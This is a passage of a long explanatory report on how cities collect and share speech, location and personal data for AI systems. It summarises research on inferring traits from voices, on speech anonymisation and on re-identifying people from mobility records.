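# Sharing and governing urban data: speech, location and personal records in city-scale AI

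## What data about residents does city-scale AI use, and who holds it?

City-scale AI means AI systems that use data from across a city to monitor, predict or run its services. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes how Alibaba's City Brain applies computer vision to traffic in China, aiming to smooth flows and help planners. In several North American cities, software now answers residents' calls about parked cars or loud parties. Systems like these rely on records of where people went, what they said and what they asked the city to do. City departments hold some of these records, contractors hold others, and companies that have no dealings with the city also hold some.

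Most of the records fall into three overlapping categories. Speech data are recordings of people talking and anything software computes from them, such as a transcript or a voiceprint (a numerical summary of a voice that can be used to recognise the speaker). Geospatial data are linked to a place, and include maps, readings from sensors at known locations, and records of where people or vehicles were. A mobility trace is a time-stamped series of locations for one person, phone or vehicle. Personal data is a legal term that in EU law covers information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so a recording or a trace can be personal data too.

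### One noise complaint

NYC311's *About NYC 311*, a history of New York's non-emergency number, includes a complaint about a neighbour's party in Jackson Heights at 12:01 AM on March 9. If a city records a call like that, the audio is speech data, and it may capture the party as well as the caller's words. The address of the party is geospatial data. The caller's name and phone number are personal data, if the operator takes them, and so is the voice if anyone could recognise it. The complaint also relates to whoever lives at the address, even though they never called the city.

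Cities differ in how much of this they keep. A speaker for New York's service told a council hearing that it often does not need a caller's name, even to open a service request, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *What specific security measures are in place to protect user data* (2024). The reason was that people who fear for their status may not call if they have to say who they are. The City of Chicago's *Privacy Policy* also allows anonymous requests. If a resident's phone shares its location, the city uses it only to help find the site of the problem, and stores only the address the resident confirms. In England, City of York Council records calls but lets a manager move a conversation to an unrecorded phone in exceptional cases, such as when recording could distress the caller.

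Part of the record then becomes public. NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests from 2010 to Present* gives the complaint type, the responding agency and the location of each request. It comes with an assurance that nothing in it identifies the customer who made the request, but the assurance does not mention the neighbour a complaint may be about. The dataset held over 40 million rows by December 2025, according to NYC Open Data's *311 Service Requests Updates*, and the city has since added columns for the police precinct and further details of the problem. Researchers can use a table like this to study noise across a whole city for free.

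### Sensors in public space

Residents produce sensor data just by passing a sensor. Loop detectors under the road register cars, cameras film junctions, and microphones pick up any sound that is loud enough. A public body usually orders the equipment and decides what it is for, but may not hold the readings. In a chapter of the *AI4X Roadmap*, a survey of AI in science by Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), the urban researcher Clayton Miller writes that most data generated in cities, other than maps, sit inside proprietary systems. His examples include traffic volumes, energy use, video, and air and water quality. A transport department may therefore depend on a supplier's software to access measurements of its own streets.

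At this stage, the AI mostly detects events, such as a crash, a queue or a person on the pavement. In *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to detect pedestrians from sound. They placed four to eight recorders at a time along a campus street in Atlanta and gathered 1,321 hours of audio. Six cameras filmed the same stretch at one frame a second so the team could mark when somebody was close to a recorder. They then trained a model to tell from the audio alone whether a pedestrian was there. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy when someone was present and when nobody was, was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model reached 65% on recordings from a courtyard without traffic.

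Kim and colleagues present microphones as a cheap complement to cameras, with possible advantages for privacy. Those advantages are less clear because their own tests suggest that a device that counts walkers may do so partly by detecting their speech. When they played the model a library of labelled sounds, it responded more strongly to singing, speech and laughter than to footsteps. They warn that such clips differ a good deal from street sound, so the result is only suggestive. The university team collected the recordings, chose their use and then released the dataset publicly, including video thumbnails, so nobody can say with confidence who holds a copy.

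### Services that residents use

Residents supply data when they use a service through a phone line, transit card or city app. The agency running the service decides how the data is used, and a contractor's software often handles it.

New Orleans uses an AI agent to answer 311 calls. The agent, which gives information but cannot open service requests, was trained on three years of residents' earlier 311 calls, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. It went into service in April 2026, as *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026) reports.

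The city's emergency line has used AI software from a company called Carbyne since 2023, and it uses a caller's location before their speech. The system has the location of every live car accident. If someone dials 911 from within 200 metres of one, an AI agent answers and asks whether they are reporting the wreck. If they say yes, it tells them that help is being arranged; otherwise, it transfers them to a human. Karl Fasold, who runs the communications district, estimates that this saves at least two hours of staff time a day, in an agency about 40% short of full staffing. During the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, the agent took the first two calls before passing them on, and the system misclassified the incident as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds. Government Technology reports that the district does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI, although the voice is obviously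 not human.

High call volumes are pushing local agencies to use AI for non-emergency calls. An Oregon centre that takes around 500,000 calls a year found that non-emergency callers were waiting on hold for up to 25 minutes, and is testing an assistant named Ava on noise and parking complaints, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). Phoenix police handled more than 605,000 non-emergency calls in a year, Phoenix New Times reports, and the city now sorts them with CallTriage, a product of the Canadian firm Versaterm. The City of Phoenix's *Vice Mayor Ann O'Brien Leads Charge to Modernize Public Safety* says CallTriage works in up to 36 languages.

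These systems can offer better access to call data as well as shorter queues. The Winnipeg Police Service (2025) listed "improving access to call data" among its goals when it expanded a similar pilot. A system that has to work out what each caller wants also produces a record of it, which is easier to search than audio recordings. The volumes are large, with New York's service receiving 11 million contacts in the first four months of fiscal 2026, according to the City of New York's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report*.

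Transit cards and apps can collect data without any conversation. Each tap of a card can give the operator a time and a station, and an app can add a location. San Francisco promises not to sell or rent personal information from its service app, SF311, and to share it only when the law requires, when the service needs it, or with providers acting on the city's behalf.

### Data from companies

A city can also buy data, or use research based on bought data. The usual sellers are data brokers, companies that collect or buy data about people and sell it. Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, name Cuebiq, SafeGraph and Unacast among the brokers that legally aggregate and sell GPS logs. Someone who lets an app track a morning run has agreed to the tracking, but the consent screen rarely makes clear that the log can be sold or that it reveals where the runner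 lives and works.

The city decides very little here. An app or its supplier collects the locations, and the broker holds them and decides how much detail a customer gets. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) is a careful example of how a customer uses such data. It uses SafeGraph's movement patterns, which the company had already added up by census block group, a small statistical area. The researchers saw no individual traces, did not try to identify anyone, and concluded that the work raises no individual-level privacy concerns. That seems right for the study itself, but someone first had to collect locations from devices, and the researchers' restraint does not affect what happens to those records.

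### Forecasting and urban foundation models

A city can use data from any of these routes to forecast how many cars will reach a junction in the next hour or how many taxis a district will need on Friday night. Until recently, engineers built a separate model for each city and task. An urban foundation model is a large model that learns from many places at once, so that others can reuse it for many tasks. *UrbanMind* (2025) lists the data these models usually learn from: transport patterns, public safety reports, environmental sensor readings, land use and traces of social behaviour.

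Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained UrbanFM, a recent example, on WorldST, a corpus of more than a billion data points. They say it covers over 100 cities, though their list of training datasets names about 50. Most entries are traffic counts, road occupancy and speeds from roadside sensors, many of them in European cities between 2015 and 2017. Others cover bus demand in Montevideo, taxi demand in Chicago, and crowd and mobile-network measurements in Nanjing. The team took the data from open city portals, other academics' published datasets, and sensor feeds such as California's highway detectors.

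Every dataset becomes a grid of numbers, with places along one side and times along the other. The Chicago taxi data, for example, cover 77 areas over 17,520 half-hours in 2021, or about 1.35 million numbers, each describing demand in an area rather than a passenger. UrbanFM groups neighbouring locations into small clusters and learns how the values at each location change over time and how those at nearby locations change together. The researchers train it by hiding future values and having it fill them in.

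On one set of 358 Californian road sensors that it had not trained on, UrbanFM's short-term forecasts were off by 15.2% on average, against 23.9% for the best of the other pretrained models under the same conditions. A tenfold increase in training data had reduced UrbanFM's error from 27.7% to 15.2%, and Chen and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off. Anyone building such a model therefore has a reason to want more of the city's records.

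They discuss privacy only briefly. They write that aggregating data into flows protects anonymity, that "theoretical re-identification risks persist", and that they "strictly adhere to differential privacy principles" when preparing the data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and researchers usually achieve it by adding noise. It is hard to find in the preparation they describe, which consists of converting formats, aligning time steps, dropping dead sensors, clipping extreme values and filling gaps. They mention no noise and give no privacy budget, the number that would set the limit. Clipping keeps a faulty sensor from distorting the data, but it does not cap one person's contribution.

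The number of cars at a junction reveals little about any driver. The data from open portals, which Chen and colleagues describe as raw logs of transit swipes, taxi trajectories and bike-sharing records, is more sensitive. Its only protection is that trips are added up by area and time slot, and a total gives little protection when it covers only one or two trips.

UrbanFM contains no speech, text or video, but its creators list incident reports and CCTV footage as later additions. Models that learn from individual movements lag behind those that use totals. *Breaking Data Silos* (2025) attributes this partly to openly available traces often being too short or unrepresentative to show how people regularly move.

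### Names, codes and totals

Under EU law, a record can remain personal data after the name is removed. The noise complaint is personal data when it includes the caller's name and number. If the city replaces the name with a code and keeps the key, the record is pseudonymised, but it is still personal data in the city's hands because the city can restore the link. Data are anonymised only when nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. A yearly total of noise complaints for a large district would normally meet that test, but a mobility trace with the name removed often would not, because the movements themselves can reveal who the person is.

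Under European data protection law, responsibility for personal data depends on who is the controller and who is the processor. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If a European city ran a line like the one in New Orleans, the communications agency would be the controller and the software company would ordinarily be its processor. The company would no longer be only a processor if it used the recordings to improve a product for its other customers, because it would then be choosing its own purpose. Whether it may do so depends largely on the contract. American cities are not subject to this law, but San Francisco's wording about providers acting on the city's behalf describes much the same relationship.

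### Three interests in conflict

Residents have an interest in keeping their voices, movements and dealings with the city private from people with no legitimate reason to know about them. The public also has an interest in access to data. Planners need traffic counts, researchers need complaint records, and a resident may want to check whether the city answers noise calls equally quickly in different districts. Companies want to earn money from the data they collect and keep it from competitors. In *Governing data in smart cities*, the OECD asks local governments for data-sharing rules that respect privacy and commercial sensitivities while meeting operational needs. Cities including Barcelona, London and New York have appointed chief data officers to lead that kind of work.

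Each interest can have a fair claim on the same dataset. New York's complaint table is useful to researchers because it gives locations, but those locations could also expose the neighbour. Miller, in the chapter on urban data, counts privacy rules among the barriers to useful urban AI but accepts that careless handling of personal data exposes people to scams and attacks. Privacy and commercial value can also align. When SafeGraph aggregates its records before supplying them, it protects the people who carried the phones and keeps its most detailed data to itself. Aggregation does little for residents who never wanted their movements recorded, and it removes the detail a planner needs to see how people cross a particular junction at night.

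## What does a recording of a city street reveal about the people in it?

Suppose a city puts a microphone on a lamp post to measure noise, and two people walk past, one of them on the phone. The ten seconds it records contain four kinds of information about them. The first is the words, which may include a name or an address. The second is the speaker's identity, which someone with another recording of the same person can check by comparing voiceprints. The third is traits such as age, accent, health and emotion, which the voice reveals at least roughly, even to a listener who doesn't know the speaker. The fourth is background sound, such as a dog, a pushchair or the door of a clinic.

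A noise monitor needs only the background, while a 311 line needs the words, and neither usually needs a voiceprint. Engineers have therefore built separate methods for separate layers, and a method that hides one layer often leaves the others as they were. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, argue that privacy takes a combination of methods, because the words, the traits or the background can each identify a speaker whose voice has been disguised. (What regulators have ruled about street sound sensors comes in a later section.)

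### Traits inferred from the voice

Guessing a trait from a voice used to require a classifier trained for that trait. An audio language model takes a recording and a written question and replies in text, so one model will attempt any trait a user asks about. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on eight traits, using 22,064 clips. Most clips came from public lectures. The team took the lecturers' details from official biographies and public records, and discarded anything a biography only implied. For age, weight and health, it used existing datasets. The team prompted each model to ignore the words and judge by qualities such as pitch and resonance, then used another model to mark the answers.

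The share of correct answers varied a great deal from trait to trait. Refusals count as wrong answers here.

| Trait | Average of nine open-source models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Health | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Age | 30.5% | 50.3% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 47.2% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 54.1% |
| Income | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education | 14.5% | 58.3% |

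Gender is the only trait that most of the models got right. The health scores are less alarming than they look, because the published examples have only two answers, healthy and ill. If those were the only options, random guessing would score 50%, and no model beat that. The health clips were also of coughs, laughs and sighs rather than speech. The income examples have three bands, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did much better than that, but the average open model did worse.

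The team ran two checks on where the answers came from. When models got only a transcript, accuracy fell below chance, so the useful information was in the sound. When they got empty audio, weaker models such as Kimi-Audio gave much the same spread of answers as with a real voice. An income estimate from one of those models mostly reflects its training data rather than the speaker, but it could still do harm if an insurer or advertiser treated it as fact.

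Lecturers speak clearly into decent microphones, mostly in English, unlike a passer-by across a busy road. Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test how well their results hold for street recordings. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. Asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy on accent by 22.1 points, though the same instruction made some other models worse.

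Some models refuse such questions. GPT-4o-Audio refused every request to guess a weight and 94% of requests to guess an income, while most of the open models answered nearly everything. When the team added a line to the prompt asking the model to avoid speculating about sensitive traits, refusals across six models rose from 28% to almost 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. Such an instruction might restrain a careless city department, but a data broker could leave it out. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe a similar imbalance across the field, with research on attacks well ahead of research on defences.

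### Clues in the background

Background sounds, such as a dentist's drill, can be a better guide to a person's job than their voice. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer 12 traits from speech and background sounds together, including occupation, habits, income and marital status. They paired an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a text model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The text model reads a transcript and a description of the sounds, then writes advice on what to listen for. After the audio model makes a guess, the text model writes short questions about clues that would support it, and the audio model answers each one "True", "False" or "Uncertain". If the answers do not support the guess, the audio model makes another. Finally, the text model merges the results from all of a person's clips.

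The paired models scored 86.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 76.9 for Gemini alone and 69.6 for the best text model working only from transcripts and descriptions. An income estimate that is nearly right earns most of the marks, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The team also asked 50 people to profile three of the individuals and allowed them to use search engines and chatbots. The participants averaged 67.3 and took about 35 minutes, while the paired models scored 89.8 on the same three individuals in about eight minutes.

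The individuals were all invented, however. Three experts searched sound libraries for clips typical of each occupation, habit or other trait. The team then attached these at random to the voices of 80 volunteers from a public speech collection, giving each invented person at least six clips. Every trait therefore had a clue that an expert had chosen to suggest it. The high score shows that the models can find a clue when there is one, but not how often ordinary street sound contains one. The paired models also beat the alternatives in a second test, which used 40 characters from recent American television dramas, but writers and actors make such characters easier to read than most people.

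The text models' errors were also mostly in one direction. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got income or social stratum wrong, more than 90% of the errors were too high.

A street microphone records most passers-by for only a few seconds, much less than six chosen clips. People it records every day, such as a stallholder or someone whose window opens above it, are at greater risk and have few ways to protect themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that adding speech-like noise and white noise to the recordings cut the average score from 86.7 to 46.2, but a resident would have to carry a noise-making device, and the noise would also spoil the city's measurements.

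### Scrambling the words and keeping the street

A city that wants only the background can try to make the speech unintelligible before anyone listens. Tailleur, Lagrange and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Content Privacy in Environmental Sound Recordings Using Segment-Wise Waveform Reversal*, do this in four steps:

1. A sound classifier checks each half-second for speech. The team set its threshold low, so that it flags doubtful cases.
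2. Where there is speech, a separation model splits the recording into the voice and everything else.
3. The software cuts the voice at its quiet moments and reverses each piece, leaving the pieces in their original order.
4. It mixes the reversed voice back into the untouched background.

The team tested voice reversal on 742 ten-second clips from noise sensors in New York, with sounds such as sirens, jackhammers and dogs. They laid audiobook readings over half of the clips. Reversing the voices raised the word error rate, the word errors in a machine transcript as a share of the words spoken, from 9.4% to 97.9%, averaged over four speech recognisers. Replacing the entire clip with white noise gave 98.5%. Software that identifies street sounds lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the margin of error. An earlier method that blurs the voice reduced that accuracy by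 25.1 points and hid fewer words.

This scrambling can be partly undone, because reversing a piece of sound twice restores it. When Tailleur and colleagues ran their process again on the scrambled clips, the word error rate fell to 54.9%, and the recognisers got a good part of the words right. Shuffling the pieces as well as reversing them kept the rate at 93.2% after a second run, but slightly reduced sound quality.

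The designers intend the method for internal use, where staff listen to recordings to label sounds or check quality, and where the designers judge the risk of someone deliberately recovering the words to be negligible. They never claimed that it would protect speakers if a city published the clips. The method deliberately keeps the timbre of the voice, because people who study urban sound want to know, for example, whether they are hearing adults or children. A listener can therefore still pick up traits such as rough age even though the words are hidden. The speaker's identity is probably exposed too, though the team did not test whether a voiceprint still matches.

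Removing the voice altogether protects privacy more. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) describes a system built for the homes of older people, after residents and carers in an earlier project objected that microphones could record their conversations. The earlier project's system stopped recording whenever it detected speech, so a background radio could leave much of a day unrecorded. The new system estimates how much of the sound is speech at each moment and frequency, and turns that part down.

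When speech was somewhat louder than the background, the speech recogniser Whisper recovered 5.2% of the words after processing, compared with 89.0% before and 2.2% by chance. This came with a larger loss of background detail. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for recognising environmental sounds was 0.574, against 0.685 for sound that never had speech in it. Software that tried to match the remaining voice to a known speaker had an error rate of 41% to 45%, where guessing gives 50%, so a little identifying information remains. Nicolaou and Efstratiou did not test for gender, age or health, and nobody has yet shown that the system works as well on a street as in a living room.

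### Why word error rate can overstate privacy

Word error rate counts the words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and it gives every word the same weight. If a caller says, "They are still playing loud music in Jackson Heights tonight", and the transcript gets only "Jackson Heights" right, the word error rate is 80%, but the transcript still reveals the neighbourhood.

The error rate can also rise without any speech being hidden, because Whisper often produces words from audio that contains no speech, as Nicolaou and Efstratiou point out. They therefore counted the words recovered instead.

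In *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026) used five hours of speech from the European Parliament to measure what happens to named entities, such as people, places, organisations, laws and dates. One of their two methods was smoothing, which blurs the sound over time but keeps the words in order. They tested smoothing against attackers who knew progressively more about it.

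At the lightest smoothing, 125 milliseconds, an ordinary speech recogniser had a word error rate of 99.8%. The team then trained the same kind of recogniser on smoothed audiobooks, as an attacker who knew the method could, and the rate fell to 60.4%. Further training on smoothed parliamentary speech lowered it to 41.3%. The smoothing was the same in every test, so the first figure mostly reflected the recogniser's lack of training on smoothed speech and overstated how safe the speech was.

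That last round of training adapted the attacker to the subject matter, and it helped most with named entities. The share of named entities that the attacker recognised at least once rose from 38% to 63%, while the share of other words rose only from 59% to 68%. Most of the gain came from entities that appeared only in the parliamentary training data, for which the hit rate rose from 13% to 46%. Recognition improved most for dates, laws and organisations, but the attacker recovered only about 5% of the people's names that had appeared in its training data.

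The test used only European Parliament speeches, and nobody has repeated it on street recordings. But the names of a city's streets, stations and schools are public, so an attacker could easily assemble suitable training material. Heavier smoothing would help, since at 375 milliseconds even the best-prepared attacker's word error rate went back up to 97.4%.

Smoothing preserves word order, so one can line up the transcript with the original and check each name in its place. Shuffling changes the order, so this check can miss a correctly recognised name that appears elsewhere in the transcript. For shuffled speech, Rajasekhar and colleagues recommend searching the whole transcript for each name. They did not try to put the shuffled blocks back in order, although people have long done that with scrambled telephone calls. The 93.2% that Tailleur and colleagues report for shuffled pieces has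 the same limitation, because their attack, running the scrambler a second time, is crude.

Word error rate can also overstate how exposed the sensitive parts of speech are. When the protection is mild, recognisers may get most ordinary words right, which lowers the overall rate, but still get names wrong.

### Changing the voice and keeping the words

An outside company that analyses a call centre's calls, by contrast, needs the words. Voice anonymisation keeps them but changes the voice. One common design encodes the speech sounds and pitch of a recording, combines them with the voiceprint of another speaker, real or artificial, and synthesises new audio. The result sounds like another person saying the same thing.

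Researchers have compared voice anonymisation systems since 2020 through the VoicePrivacy Challenge. In the 2024 edition, entrants had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the test as a game against an attacker who has a copy of the anonymisation system and several recordings of the person they want to identify. The attacker runs those recordings through the system, retrains a speaker-recognition model on other anonymised speech, and scores how closely each anonymised clip matches the person.

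The attacker then has to choose how close a match to accept. A lenient threshold accepts strangers, and a strict one misses the right person. The challenge reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. A higher rate means better privacy, and at 50% the attacker is guessing. The 2024 challenge grouped its entrants into bands with minimum rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

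Within each band, systems compete on how useful the speech still is. An ordinary speech recogniser transcribes it, and here a low word error rate is good, because the systems are meant to preserve the words. Another model tries to recognise four emotions in recordings of ten actors. The speech for the privacy test comes from audiobooks, which sound very different from a distressed 911 call.

A system's score also depends on the attacker used to test it. The organisers of the 2026 challenge adopted a stronger attacker, pretrained on large amounts of converted speech. *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents a system for anonymising live speech, therefore reports its scores for the two editions of the challenge separately.

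A more basic objection is that the equal error rate is an average, so it can look reassuring while some people remain easy to identify. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) tested one of the challenge's baseline systems against two attackers, each with 30 recordings of every speaker. One attacker averaged the 30 into a single voiceprint, and the other compared a clip with each recording and kept the closest match. Their equal error rates were almost the same, at 36.3% and 35.1%. But with a threshold so strict that only one stranger in 10,000 would wrongly match, the averaging attacker found 0.18% of the true matches and the other found 18.8%.

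With 200 recordings per speaker, the second attacker found 52.8%. Most residents do not have that much speech online, but a councillor or a podcaster may. An attacker who also knows where a recording was made has fewer candidates to consider.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also report that simple classifiers recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. This finding is less secure than the one about identity, because they give no detailed figures for it and a simpler attack did no better than chance. For part of the experiment they also chose replacement voices by gender and accent, so it is hard to tell how much the classifiers were detecting the original speaker's traits and how much the replacement's. Still, changing the voice does not guarantee that these traits are hidden. Anonymisation deliberately keeps the words, so someone who gives their name and address on a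 call is still easy to identify. In the 2024 challenge, it was also meant to preserve emotion. Background sounds need separate treatment.

### Keeping measurements instead of sound

A sensor that only has to report sirens may not need to pass on any audio. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) showed that software can still infer age, gender and ethnicity from recordings after other methods have masked the speech. They then built a library that turns each short stretch of sound into a few simple measurements, such as its loudness and how evenly its energy is spread across frequencies, and passes only these to applications.

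The measurements were enough to classify a standard set of urban sounds with 97.1% accuracy. By the team's own index, they leaked 60.6% less about speakers' age, gender and ethnicity than existing techniques. The device needs about 10 milliseconds to process half a second of sound, so it can do the work on the spot. The background layer stays exposed because the device is meant to detect it. The city also has no recording to check if a resident disputes a noise fine or an engineer suspects that the sensor is mistaking motorbikes for drills.

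## What do location records reveal when names are removed?

A phone stays with its owner all day, unlike a street microphone. Organisations that share mobility traces from phones or transit cards usually delete the names or replace them with codes first. This protects people less than it seems to, because hardly any two traces are the same, and someone who knows a small part of one can often find the rest.

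### Why a few points are enough

The best-known evidence comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave only the hour and the area around an antenna, but four such points were enough to pick out 95% of the people.

Singling out means picking out exactly one record, and it does not require a name. Re-identification also links that record to a known person, so an attacker must learn the four points from another source, perhaps from geotagged posts or by seeing the person. The 95% figure therefore measures how little an attacker needs to know, not how often anyone has re-identified people this way.

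Location traces are distinctive because people return to the same few places, and each person has a different set. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied a week of phone records from a large Chinese city. On average, people spent 83% of their time at their five most-visited towers, and those five towers were enough to distinguish more than 95% of people.

Suppose a phone company in a city of 600,000 people publishes a month of everyone's location traces, with codes in place of names. A man looking for a colleague's trace could quickly narrow down the candidates.

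| What he knows about her | Traces that still match |
|---|---|
| She lives in the city | 600,000 |
| Her home area, where 1 resident in 200 lives | 3,000 |
| Her work area, where 1 in 60 of her neighbours works | 50 |
| She was near the concert hall at 9 pm last Friday, like 1 in 50 of those left | 1 |

None of these facts is secret, and she may have mentioned all three over lunch. Once he has her trace, he can see where she went for the rest of the month, including weekly visits to a clinic that she has told nobody about.

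Several neighbours who work together might go to the same concert, so their location records could look alike even for that evening, while someone with an unusual commute stands out from home and work alone. The review *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding by Zang and others that the two towers a person visits most, probably those near home and work, could identify up to 35% of a network's users.

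### Larger datasets and coarser records

Some researchers objected that high uniqueness resulted from small datasets, and that in a dataset covering a whole country, most people's records would match someone else's. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of records for a million people to test whether people are harder to single out in larger datasets. The share of people singled out by three known points fell slowly, from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. They also tested El Emam's method of estimating uniqueness from a sample, which assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. Using 200,000 of the traces, the method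 predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%.

For larger populations they had to extrapolate. Their statistical model estimated uniqueness at 93% for 60 million people and four points. When they varied the model's inputs, its lowest estimate for 20 million people was 43%. They also proved that uniqueness falls more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extended from the slope at one million people gives a minimum. That minimum is 22% with four points and 87% with five. It is safer to use than the model's estimate because it needs fewer assumptions. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

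People are also easier to single out when their phones create records more often. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and more points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. Only 37% of mobile users there were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States, and people who rarely call leave few records to match. GPS logs are much more detailed than call records, and Farzanehfar and colleagues expect them to be more distinctive.

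Transit card records have the same weakness. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) examined a public release of trips made with Myki, Melbourne's transit card. One of the researchers looked up his own trips on the card's website, which gives times to the second. One of his touch-on times matched 48 cards in the release, and two together matched only his. The team then used their own cards to help find other people's cards, including those of people who had never registered.

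Pursuit's *Two data points enough to spot you in open transport records* reports that even with times rounded to five minutes, five random touch-ons singled out more than half of the cards. Two were enough if the attacker also knew the locations.

### Single trips

A publisher can also drop the codes, so that nothing links one of a person's trips to the next. New York's bike-share scheme, Citi Bike, did this. Its files gave the start and end of each ride, the rider's gender and birth year, and whether the rider was an annual subscriber.

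In *A Tale of Twenty-Two Million Citi Bike Rides*, Schneider found that someone who knew a subscriber's gender, birth year, starting station and starting hour could identify the exact ride 84% of the time. A co-worker who saw her unlock a bike outside the office could then look up where she went. The figure was 92% for women, because men took 77% of subscribers' rides, leaving fewer women's rides that could be confused with one another. An observer who knew the day but not the hour could still identify 28% of all rides and 49% of women's.

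These figures describe single rides. The observer has to know about the start of a ride and learns only how it ended, which is much less than a month of someone's movements. The figures are also out of date, because Citi Bike's current files leave out gender and birth year, as its *System Data* page shows. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still cites Schneider for the claim that the scheme's rides "can be re-identified at high rates", but Schneider's analysis does not show that for the current files. Those files still include start times and stations, so someone who noticed the exact minute a ride began might well find it.

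Live feeds of parked scooters also reveal trips. Operators publish the location of each available scooter so that travel apps can display it. A scooter disappears from the feed when someone rents it and reappears where they leave it. Operators are supposed to give it a new random code after each trip to hide the link between the start and end points. *Precision Leads Recalling You! Improved Location Privacy for Shared Mobility Services* (Das and Nicklas, 2026) matched these points without the codes, using details such as the vehicle type, the remaining battery range and coordinates precise to about 11 centimetres.

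Researchers collected a month of data from Brussels and a week from Bamberg, a German university town, and report recovering the start and end of 83% of scooter trips in Brussels and 80% in Bamberg. They had no operator records, so in Brussels they checked their results against the 12% of entries in which a scooter's code had not changed as it should have. The accuracy for the rest is less certain. The feed doesn't show who was riding, but a trip from one person's door to another's may be easy to link to a rider. Publishing less precise values and removing some fields stopped up to 97% of the attacks. App users don't need a scooter's position to the nearest 11 centimetres to find it, so this protection seems unlikely to inconvenience them much.

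### Rebuilding movements from totals

Many organisations publish only totals, such as the number of phones at each tower every half hour. Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct individual people's movements from these totals, with no other information. For example, if the count at a suburban tower is one phone at 3:00 am and one at 3:30, it is probably the same phone.

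Their attack applies that reasoning to everyone at once. Between midnight and 6 am, it assumes people stay put and matches each position to a nearby one in the next half hour. During the day, it assumes people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, so someone who has gone from *p*₁ to *p*₂ should next be near *p*₂ + (*p*₂ − *p*₁). An algorithm then finds the set of matches with the smallest total distance between predicted and actual positions.

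This produces a separate set of traces for each day. To join them, the attack compares how often each trace visits each tower, using the formula

*G* = *H*(both days together) − ½ [*H*(day 1) + *H*(day 2)].

*H* is entropy, which measures how widely the visits are spread across towers. If both days cover the same towers in the same proportions, combining them adds no spread and *G* is close to 0. For two different people, *G* is usually close to 1.

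Xu and colleagues turned two real sets of traces into totals, ran the attack and compared the results with the originals. The attack placed mobile app users at the right tower in the right half hour 91% of the time, and a phone operator's customers 73% of the time. In a separate test on the operator's data, accuracy fell from 99% with 1,000 people to about 50% with 100,000. Replacing towers with whole districts made the attack more accurate, because people change district less often, but also made the rebuilt traces less distinctive.

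The attack relies on the strong assumptions that the totals are exact, have no gaps, and cover the same people throughout. Real phone records have gaps, which Xu and colleagues filled by assuming that people moved in a straight line between known positions. The attack predicts daytime movement the same way, so filling the gaps may well have made the test easier.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the trajectory recovery attack from its published description because the original data and code were not available. On public data from Beijing and from taxis in Porto, the original method reached at most 41%. Their improved version reached 54% in Beijing and 32% in Porto. They conclude that the leak is real but that the first results were exaggerated.

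Their test was harsh in some ways. The Beijing data covered about 40 people, whose records the team had shifted in time to make them overlap, and taxis do not stay in one place at night. But if the method worked as well as first reported, it should have easily separated the records of such a small group. I would not expect either set of accuracy figures to hold in another city.

For a city deciding what to publish, the attack's assumptions matter more than the percentages. A count of cars passing a junction covers different cars every hour, so the attack does not apply to it. Hourly counts of every phone in every district come much closer to meeting the assumptions. The attack requires complete totals, and a city can break that requirement by leaving out small counts or by adding noise, which differential privacy does in a measured way. D'Silva and colleagues list several other attacks on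 totals, designed to find out only whether a certain person is in the data.

### Models trained on traces

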